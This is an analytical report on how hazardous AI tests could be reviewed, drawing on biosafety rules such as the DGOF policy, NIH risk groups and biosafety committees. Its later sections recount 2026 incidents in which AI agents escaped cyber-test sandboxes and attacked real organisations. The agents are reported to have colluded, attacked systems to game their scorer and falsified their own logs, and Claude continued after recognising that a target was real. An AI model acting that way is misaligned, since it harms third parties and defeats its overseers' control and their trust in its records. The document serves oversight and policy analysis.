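**Unmade designs** show the limits of the rule most clearly. The university could ask a model for hundreds of designs for dangerous agents and store them on a server without needing review from the ITPRB. The danger is that someone steals the designs and makes them, not that a laboratory accident happens, so reducing it is a matter of information security. The result of the test would also be uncertain because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, someone would need to make and evaluate the designs to learn whether they had practical value or posed a real risk.

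**The trial with novices** takes place in a laboratory but stays outside the DGOF definition as long as the material is harmless and the procedure can't produce anything harmful. The IBC may still have to review it if the participants handle recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the level of scrutiny depends partly on containment. An ethics board would normally consider the risks to the participants.

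Of the five, only **the agent that someone makes** can require ITPRB review, and it doesn't always. Making a harmless enzyme that a model designed, for example, would not be potential DGOF research. But if the test is meant to show whether Alder 6 can design an agent with one of the seven properties, making the design to find out counts as *seeking* that outcome. If the consequences could be serious, the experiment is DGOF research and the government won't fund it.

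The ITPRB cannot make such a test permissible by approving it. If the project is only potential DGOF research, the plan for reducing risks has to remove the possibility of a DGOF result, which may be what the evaluator wanted to measure. Federally funded evaluators will therefore have to use harmless substitutes or stop at the design stage, and accept weaker evidence about what the model can do. This tradeoff is reasonable because missing a dangerous capability is less worrying than creating a new pathogen to test for it.

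### What a laboratory trial with novices found

Hong and colleagues published a trial in February 2026 that illustrates the fourth kind of test. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other, so the result is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to about 6 points better. A very large uplift in completing the whole sequence is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't exclude a near doubling of the success rate.

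SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The result may not hold for long, because the trial took place in 2025 and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes might help more. A developer should not cite this trial as evidence about a model released in late 2026.

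### Should computational work need review?

The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records an April 2025 workshop attended by about 250 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. The record focuses on publishing results and models, but many participants wanted review to begin much earlier.

The main argument for leaving computational work outside oversight is that it typically poses no risk by itself. Somebody has to turn the output into a physical agent, which still tends to take specialised knowledge, resources and a laboratory. One speaker, London, thought that all computational research might have some potential for misuse but that only a small part raised clear concerns. Reviewing all of it would take time from harmless projects, including work on vaccines and treatments. Girish Patangay of the Chan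 Zuckerberg Initiative also noted that computational work is easy to move. Strict rules in one country might therefore send it to another.

The main argument for review is that nobody can take back a design or a model after releasing it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, described the publication stage as "way too late" to stop dangerous work. A researcher whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal or put it online. Review would also come too late if it waited until someone planned to make the agent, because that person may have no connection with the university that designed it and is unlikely to file an attestation.

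Many participants preferred a tiered system in which most computational work would go ahead freely and only the riskiest would get a full review. They suggested a list of "capabilities of concern" to help researchers sort their projects, and "if-then" commitments, under which stricter controls would apply once a tool reached a certain ability. Some also discussed registering projects in advance with either the researcher's institution or a new outside body. Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies work much like the if-then commitments.

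The best practical evidence came from Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The National Academies report that his laboratory was already extending its reviews of dangerous biology to computational work, so such review is feasible. But he said the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release. He also doubted that tiers of access would work well for a biological design system, because a person either has access or doesn't, and "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control."

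The argument has continued since the new policy appeared. In *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed that policies on dual-use research, meaning research that people could also misuse, should reflect the risks from new technologies such as AI and acknowledge the benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

The case for reviewing AI tests is much stronger for design tools than for question sets, because a working design could save an attacker a great deal of effort, while a score on a question set gives them almost no help. A modest rule could require institutional review when a test generates designs for dangerous agents, even if nobody plans to make the agents. The reviewers could ask whether the test needs real designs, who can read them and when the university will delete them. The 2024 guidance recommended something similar, though it focused more on developing models than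 on testing them.

The main federal safeguard between a design and a physical agent is currently screening orders for synthetic DNA. The White House issued a national screening policy on 5 November. According to the Congressional Research Service, recipients of federal life-science funds must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

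The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The November policy falls short of that because it relies on the conditions of federal funding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to write the screening standards, has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't detect.

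## How containment lowers the level of review in biology, and whether it can for AI

Most laboratory biology is far less hazardous than dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and goes through a separate biosafety system. That system matches the level of review to the hazard, and some experiments need no approval. An AI developer could argue that a cyber test on a sealed machine, with no real targets, should be treated the same way.

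At most, this argument could excuse the developer from review of the activity, which is the kind an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) does. It doesn't apply to review of the result.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists rate the organism and the laboratory on separate scales. The risk groups in the current Guidelines from NIH (2024) describe how dangerous an organism is to a healthy adult:

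- **Risk group 1:** not associated with disease.
- **Risk group 2:** causes disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- **Risk group 3:** causes serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may exist.
- **Risk group 4:** likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment.

Each laboratory biosafety level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4 (the strictest), combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. Researchers can also use biological containment, which means choosing or altering an organism so that it can't easily infect anything or survive outside the laboratory. According to NIH, these biological barriers can reduce the chance of spread by many orders of magnitude.

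An agent's risk group and biosafety level (BSL) often have the same number, but the planned work can call for a higher or lower level. Researchers may grow dengue virus, which is in risk group 2, at BSL-2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it. A strain that has irreversibly lost what made it harmful may qualify for a lower level. The researcher makes the first assessment and, for all but the least hazardous work, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has to approve it. Even with these scales, NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

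### Who has to approve an experiment

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the draft of the broader policy that would replace the Guidelines. Comments closed in October, and NIH doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will apply until about the middle of 2027 at the earliest.

The main levels of review compare as follows.

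| Who reviews the work | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC approve it first | A few especially hazardous kinds of genetic work, such as cloning genes for the most potent toxins | New agents with no risk group or recommended containment; first requests to lower containment for risk groups 3 and 4 |
| The IBC approves it first | Genetic modification of organisms in risk groups 2 to 4 | Unmodified organisms in risk groups 3 and 4; most modified organisms |
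| One or more IBC members approve it first on the committee's behalf | Not allowed | Unmodified organisms in risk group 2; modified organisms in risk group 1; well-characterised cell lines |
| The researcher notifies the IBC when the work starts | Genetic work with harmless microbes that isn't exempt | No such level |
| Nobody | Exempt experiments, including most work with the bacterium *E. coli* K-12 | Unmodified organisms in risk group 1 |

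K-12 is a laboratory strain that can't normally colonise the human gut, partly because it lacks a surface coating needed to attach there, according to the University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines*. Some other laboratory strains, such as BL21, may still be able to colonise the gut and are not exempt. The exemption also depends on how researchers use K-12. The University of Utah's *FACT SHEET* lists uses that are not exempt, including cultures of more than 10 litres and work with toxin genes or with DNA from risk groups 3 and 4.

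*Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026), from Middle Tennessee State University, describes a similar exemption for synthetic genetic material that cannot copy itself in a living cell, is not designed to insert itself into DNA, and does not produce an extremely potent toxin.

At Cleveland State University, the lead researcher is responsible for deciding whether an experiment with *E. coli* K-12 needs review. Researchers can't create new exemptions, though, because NIH decides in advance which kinds of experiment qualify. Under UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*, exempt projects get local authorization faster, so they still get some scrutiny.

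Strong physical barriers don't earn any of these exemptions. To get the lightest review, a researcher must use well-understood material that would do little harm if it escaped. Biological containment can help with that, because the barrier is part of the organism and stays with it after an escape. Exempt K-12 work usually takes place at BSL-1, the lowest level, while genetic work that needs BSL-3 or BSL-4 gets more review.

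The draft has no equivalent of the exempt list, so modified K-12 would apparently need approval from at least one IBC member. That would slightly raise the level of review for some of the safest genetic work. Members reviewing a project on the committee's behalf could refer it to the full committee if they had doubts, and would have to report every approval.

Organisms that AI helps to design could face the strictest level of review. The draft's definition of a "novel" agent includes organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If such an agent has no risk group or recommended containment level, NIH must approve the work before the IBC can. An experiment outside the DGOF definition could therefore still need federal approval if the institution receives NIH money. An AI company without NIH funding would only be encouraged to follow the policy.

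### What a researcher must show to use less containment

Researchers who want less containment than the default must produce evidence. For example, the current Guidelines require BSL-4 by default for transferring DNA from a risk group 4 organism into a harmless microbe. They allow BSL-2 if researchers demonstrate that the microbe contains only a "totally and irreversibly defective" fraction of the source organism's genome.

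The Guidelines set a similar test for flu viruses with a minority of their genes from highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu. Before lowering containment to BSL-2, the IBC should consider whether the new virus multiplies less and is less virulent than the original in at least two kinds of animal. This evidence is about the organism, so a good safety record at the laboratory would not be enough.

Under the draft, a request to NIH would have to describe the agent, every modification and the planned experiments, and include the IBC's risk assessment and supporting data, such as evidence that the agent has lost a harmful function. NIH would publish its approvals, and IBCs could then approve lower containment for the same agents without going back to NIH. In June, NIH (2026) was still considering whether to decide every such request itself. The draft's approach seems sensible because laboratories wouldn't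 have to repeat safety work that another laboratory has done.

NIH is more cautious when researchers know too little about the risks, as with gene drives, which are engineered elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow. Work with organisms that carry one requires at least BSL-2 containment, and NIH suggests considering stricter containment until there is enough safety data to justify less.

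Under the draft, even a project that only one committee member had approved would leave a record for outsiders to examine, because the institution would publish the committee's minutes and incident reports. The institution would also have to notify NIH promptly of serious incidents. Approval would last at most three years, and the IBC or its delegate would have to approve any change that could affect safety.

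### A committee that is partly external

Like the current Guidelines, the draft requires an IBC to have at least five members, including at least two with no other affiliation with the institution. These outside members represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members who take part in a project or have a financial interest in it may not review it, but they may answer the committee's questions.

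An IBC therefore falls between internal and external review. It is more independent than a researcher's own judgement, and the outside members can ask questions that colleagues would avoid. But the institution appoints the committee, and on a committee of five the three insiders can outvote the two outsiders.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, worry that bodies such as institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) may not be objective enough about the research they oversee. They also want an overseer that is neither hostile to scientists nor, like NIH, a funder of their work.

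A similar committee at an AI company would be better than letting the test team approve its own hazardous tests. But a committee made up mostly of company employees would not be an independent external evaluator under the EU Code.

### Contained-use law in the EU and Britain

EU law relies on a public authority where the American system often relies on an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Directive 2009/41/EC, on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, sorts work into four classes from negligible to high risk, each with a matching level of containment. Under the text adopted in 2009, a user must notify the national authority before using premises for the first time. After that, new class 1 work can start without further notice if the user keeps a record of each risk assessment. Class 2 work requires notification, and classes 3 and 4 require the authority's written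 consent.

If it is unclear which class applies, the user must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies less strict ones. Great Britain's contained-use regulations of 2014 have the same four classes and also require consent for the top two.

These laws apply to private companies regardless of who funds the work. That makes them a better model for AI than the NIH Guidelines, because private companies build most of the most capable models, and a condition on research grants would miss many of their tests. The laws also show that notification can be useful even if nobody approves each experiment, because requiring a company to register its premises and keep records gives inspectors somewhere to start.

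### Why containment doesn't make DGOF research fundable

The policy on DGOF research gives containment much less weight, and its ban on funding applies even in a BSL-4 laboratory. The risk plan for potential DGOF research includes safeguards such as restricted access to the laboratory, but the US government specifies that it is "not a plan on how to allow for the performance" of DGOF research.

Both systems can apply to the same bird flu research. NIH's draft sets enhanced BSL-3 containment for experiments with H5N1 strains that spread between mammals through the air. A federally funded project to make a strain spread more easily would probably also count as DGOF research, and stronger containment wouldn't change that.

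The definitions in the DGOF policy suggest why. Biosafety rules mainly guard against accidents, such as a spill or an infected worker, which physical barriers are good at preventing. The DGOF policy also addresses theft, deliberate misuse and dangerous knowledge. Its definition of serious consequences can include an "information hazard", and physical containment can't stop a method from spreading after someone publishes it.

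The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that better containment cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If an escape would kill 10 people, expected deaths fall from 0.1 a year to 0.001, but they would still be 1,000 a year if an escape would kill 10 million. A government could reasonably accept the first risk but refuse to fund work that carries the second.

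The policy treats an excellent laboratory no better than a careless one. A scientist at the excellent laboratory could fairly object if accidents were the only risk, but there is also concern about what happens to the organism and the knowledge afterwards.

### The case for lighter review of sealed AI tests

Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, gives a model published hacking puzzles on a machine with no network connection, then wipes the machine afterwards. If the model succeeds, it has only broken into small practice programs.

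Testing a model on a harmless puzzle looks a lot like low-risk laboratory work. Requiring an outsider to approve each run would take reviewers away from more dangerous tests and slow down Alder's safety team. Alder might respond by testing less often, which would probably make its releases more dangerous. It also seems unfair to demand more paperwork for a harmless puzzle than for most experiments with E. coli K-12.

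But the biological precedent only partly supports Alder. K-12 is exempt because it does little harm outside the laboratory, and the closest AI equivalent is a model too weak to do damage even with an internet connection. A small model that has been public for years might qualify. Testing a model on a sealed machine is more like working in a good laboratory, which isn't grounds for an exemption.

Alder tests a new frontier model to find out what it can do, so it can't assume the answer when deciding how much review the test needs. Biologists deal with a similar problem by starting from the risk group of the original organism and adjusting for the changes they have made. Alder could start from the abilities of its strongest earlier model, assume the new one is at least as dangerous, and isolate it accordingly. It could then relax the isolation as results came in.

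That would be a reasonable way to decide how carefully to run a test. But someone still has to check Alder's starting assumption, and in biology the researcher usually doesn't do this alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A test can be dangerous because of what people learn from it. If Alder asks a model for designs of dangerous organisms, sealing the computer doesn't help once an employee copies the designs to a laptop.

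One could reply that this objection applies to only some tests. An attacker learns very little from a score on published puzzles, and for more sensitive tests the developer can keep the full answers inside a secure system and release only the scores. I find this convincing for most question sets. But when a test produces working designs or attacks, someone has to check information security as well as the sandbox, so the developer can't claim that isolation alone has made the test safe.

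A laboratory can also destroy its cultures at the end of an experiment. An AI developer usually wants to keep the model and sell it, and the model is just as capable after the test environment is closed.

This matters less for review of the activity than for review of the result, which covers whether the model is safe to release. The model would have existed without the test. But testers sometimes create a more dangerous version, for example by removing the model's refusals or training it further on virology. That version is a product of the test, much as a modified organism is a product of an experiment, so the plan for the test should cover who can use it and when the developer will delete it.

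The most serious objection is that a model may search for weaknesses in its container and exploit them, which a bacterium can't do. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The same sandbox that reliably contained last year's model may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

Alder could reply that its machine has no network connection, so the model cannot get out. This reply is strong for a simple test but weaker for one that needs internet access, cloud computers or a large simulated network, because the barrier is then partly software that the model might learn to break. How far Alder can trust the container depends on the model's hacking ability, which may be what Alder is trying to measure.

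AI also lacks agreed hazard groups. Biologists at different universities can look up an organism and find the same risk group, but no common list assigns AI models to groups. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, measure different things. A model is harder to classify than a bacterium because new tools can quickly change what it can do.

Regulators could start with rough groups and improve them. NIH issued its first guidelines almost 50 years ago and is still revising them, so a classification doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the meantime, the biological precedent favours caution. Under NIH's draft, an unlisted organism isn't automatically in risk group 1, and a new agent with no recommended containment needs federal approval. If regulators treated AI models the same way, a new frontier model would begin with more outside review than it gets now.

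The EU's Code has no exemption for sealed tests, and the American state laws don't require anyone to approve a test. A developer that wants lighter review because its tests are contained would therefore need a new rule.

I would support a lower level of review for a simple offline test, as long as the reduction applied only to review of the test itself. It would require a published description of what qualifies, written by someone other than the developer, and a record that an inspector could check. Otherwise, the developer could decide for itself what counts as "low risk".

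### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues have tried to bring a tiered system to AI, but for training data rather than tests. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The researchers chose the name to recall biosafety levels (BSLs), but stress that there is "no other relationship" between the two systems. For instance, a dataset at BDL-3 needn't come from an experiment at BSL-3.

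The tiers depend on what an AI system could learn from the data. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data that could teach a model general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-4, the top tier, covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains.

Restrictions increase with the tier. Users would need managed access at BDL-1, accreditation at BDL-2, and approval for their particular use at BDL-3. BDL-4 would add screening in advance. For the top two tiers, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment", where they bring their code to the data and only checked outputs can leave.

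Some evidence suggests that controlling training data can limit what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, its predictions improved. This suggests that the missing data mattered, but also shows that someone with the data can undo the protection.

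Bloomfield and colleagues call their tiers preliminary. They assume that a model mainly gains abilities closely related to what its training data describes. If models can learn dangerous properties from ordinary sequence data, the tiers will need revision. Several models already predict how well viruses survive and spread without using the extra laboratory measurements that the higher tiers restrict.

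The proposal doesn't settle when an AI test needs review, but parts of it would help. Datasets are easier to classify than models because they don't gain new abilities when someone adds a tool. A test can also create restricted data. If Alder's model designed virus variants and a laboratory measured which were more transmissible, the results could belong in BDL-4 even if the original questions were harmless. Evaluators could do that work in a trusted research environment and release only a score, which would partly solve the information problem of sealed tests.

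Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the researcher make the first classification decision before collecting data, and that an institutional or regional committee review it by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, which would include experts in AI, would write the rules and review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as universities.

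## What shows that a hazardous test was contained

A developer that wants lighter review for a sealed test has to show that the seal works. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents in their cyber tests had acted against real organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both thought their agents could not reach the internet.

### The evidence a developer would need

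A claim of containment covers a particular kind of test in a particular environment. The failures of 2026 suggest that a developer would need seven kinds of evidence to support it.

| Evidence | Who can verify it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A written scope: model version, tools, time limit, permitted targets and forbidden actions | A reviewer who doesn't work on the test | Read it before the run and compare it with the instructions the model will receive |
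| Isolation confirmed by trial | Security testers from outside the test team, preferably from outside the company | Try to reach the internet, neighbouring systems and other agents from inside the environment |
| No live credentials or real targets | The same testers | Search the environment for working passwords, and check that the invented companies and addresses don't belong to anyone |
| Complete logs | An auditor | Compare the model's transcripts with network records that the model cannot alter |
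| Limits on who can reach the model and the results | A security auditor | Compare the list of permitted people with the records of who had access |
| A named person able to stop the run | An inspector on site | Order a stop during a harmless run, without warning, and time it |
| Incident reports | A regulator or auditor | Compare the reports with the alerts from the monitoring system, and ask why staff closed each alert |

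A reviewer can check a test's scope by reading it, but has to try to defeat the isolation to know whether it works, because network diagrams and settings show only what the engineers meant to build. That attempt should resemble the real test. A technician's failure to open a web page is little evidence that the isolation will hold when thousands of agents probe it for days.

The developer needs most of this evidence before the run. Logs and incident reports can show afterward that a test stayed contained, but by then it is too late to prevent an attack.

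The amount of evidence should depend on the test. For Alder's published hacking puzzles, a page or two might be enough if the machine has no network hardware, because an inspector can open the machine and check.

### How OpenAI lost track of its agents

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI describes the test environment as separate from the public internet and from its own internal systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The agents could fetch the software packages they needed from a shared internal service. That service had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents used them to get out of the test environment.

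Agents first reached the internet through the service on 26 May, during earlier work. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within a day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

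Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. The agents therefore had a way out for most of the 55 days between 26 May and 20 July, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in.

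A reviewer who asked which shared systems the agents could reach would have learned about the package service. The reviewer could not have known about the hidden flaws from reading the plans, but could have told OpenAI to assume that a model built to find software flaws would find one in that service.

The mistake on 27 June is harder to excuse because the run continued even after responders had traced the alert to its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Naming a person who can stop a test isn't enough without a rule for when to stop it.

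The tasks also encouraged agents to look for a way out of the sandbox. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to probe the sandbox. A written scope should therefore explain how the developer checked that the tasks are solvable and when each run will end.

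### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six of those runs. All six involved test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests.

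Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines had an open connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The earliest case dates from April, and neither company noticed the problem until Anthropic's review in late July, about three months later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything either.

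OpenAI's agents had to find a new flaw to escape their test environment, but Claude did not, because its test machine had an internet connection. Someone could have discovered the connection in minutes by trying to open a public web page from that machine. Anthropic accepts that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to monitor the runs live.

In the most serious case, the invented company that Claude was told to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. A quick search for the name would have revealed the clash. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

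Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An auditor who read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. So a developer can't show that its tests stayed contained by having someone read a sample of the logs. An automatic search of all the network records for outside connections would be much more convincing.

Developers run hazardous tests before they know how a new model will behave, so they shouldn't rely on its good behaviour for containment. For example, a model may not stop when it realises that a target is real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model did stop, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions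 from these three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It had identified all three incidents by the next day but did not notify Irregular and the affected organisations until 27 July. An incident plan could set a shorter deadline for warning people whose passwords a model has taken.

### Tests with the internet left on

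AISI's incident was different because its agents were supposed to have open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", which also include disabling some safety filters.

On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity had begun on 25 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026).

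AISI ended the tests after detecting the activity. Out-Law reports that AISI identified five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

An inspector who compared AISI's network with its design would have found nothing wrong, because the design included the open connection. A reviewer needed to question the design itself, and could have asked for a list of forbidden actions, a short list of permitted websites and a person watching the traffic.

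A small, closely watched pilot would probably have revealed the problem too. If 8% of runs go wrong, as they did here, a pilot of 30 runs has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.92³⁰) of including at least one bad run.

OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before AISI's runs began. AISI is a public body with no model to sell, so commercial pressure doesn't explain what happened. A government evaluator can be independent enough to review a company's results and still need outside review of its own hazardous tests.

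A test with open internet access can't qualify for an exemption based on containment. The evaluator has to argue instead that the remaining risk to outsiders, who have not agreed to take part, is acceptable. There can still be good reasons to allow access, because a model may behave differently without it. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk.

### What METR and Redwood added

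METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried it out together, so it counts as one investigation rather than two.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A trial of the isolation should therefore check both whether agents can reach the internet and whether they can reach each other.

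According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The finding that matters most for claims of containment is that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI had written that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record, but an auditor would need to see that record. METR found no sign that agents had managed to delete logs afterwards, though it couldn't rule this out.

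METR's questions also improved the evidence. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escapes in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that no unexplained redaction was important to its conclusions. The investigators didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but these advisers were assisting its lawyers.

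The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI to say why the run continued on 27 June and whether the new barriers are good enough. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover root causes and check whether a developer's fixes would address them. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What the two companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation. It is also building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

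The most useful change may be a new rule for alerts that suggest a serious breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

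OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company developed the monitoring after learning what to look for.

The changes did not prevent another escape. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This time OpenAI discovered the problem in its own systems and paused training of its most capable models, which is better than what happened in June. But a list of improvements doesn't prove that a test was contained.

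In November OpenAI went further and committed, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), to training frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models also continuously try to escape from the research environment. These attempts could support a claim of isolation, but OpenAI runs them and judges the results. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which an outside inspector could check by timing it.

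Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on the firms that supply its test environments. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. When Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it was discussing with METR an outside review that would include access to all the transcripts.

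Anthropic also decided to handle the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This seems wise, because when two companies share a test, each can assume the other has checked the connection.

### Could a safety case earn a test an exemption?

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

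OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways. The blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases before release, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A hazardous test is a much narrower context than a public release, so the safety case for a test should be easier to make.

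For example, Alder might claim that a planned cyber test of Alder 6 can't affect any system outside its test laboratory. To support this, it would have to argue that the model can't reach another network, that nobody can take dangerous results away, and that someone will notice and stop the run if a barrier fails. It would need evidence from the table above for each part. Alder would also have to state its assumptions, such as that the model can't break the software that isolates it.

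Writing the argument down can expose mistakes about probability. Suppose each of two barriers fails in one run in 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one run in 10,000. But if both depend on the same service, a single flaw could defeat them together, and both could fail in as many as one run in 100.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Even if each run had only a one-in-10,000 chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape over 20,000 independent runs would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. A safety case for a test should therefore cover the whole series of runs, not just one.

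OpenAI could probably have written a persuasive safety case for its cyber tests in April 2026, citing the blocked internet access, the separate environments and the monitoring. The escape on 26 May would have disproved its main claim. The safety case would have helped only if it had required someone to withdraw it and stop the tests.

A regulator could reasonably exempt a test from separate outside approval of every run if someone independent of the developer has examined the safety case and confirmed the isolation by trial. Without that outside examination, the regulator would still be relying on the developer's word. The exemption would cover a defined kind of test, and it would lapse if the developer changed the model, tools or network, or found an outside connection it couldn't explain.

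OpenAI's current process does not guarantee that outside check. Under the November policy, a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has separately said that it wants outsiders to assess its safety cases. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has since called for shared rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability limits, but it did not specify the exact threshold.

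If a new model may be better at hacking than any previously tested against the barrier, the developer would need more than a well-examined safety case. It would also need barriers that don't depend on software, such as a machine with no physical connection to any network, or an outside review of that particular test.

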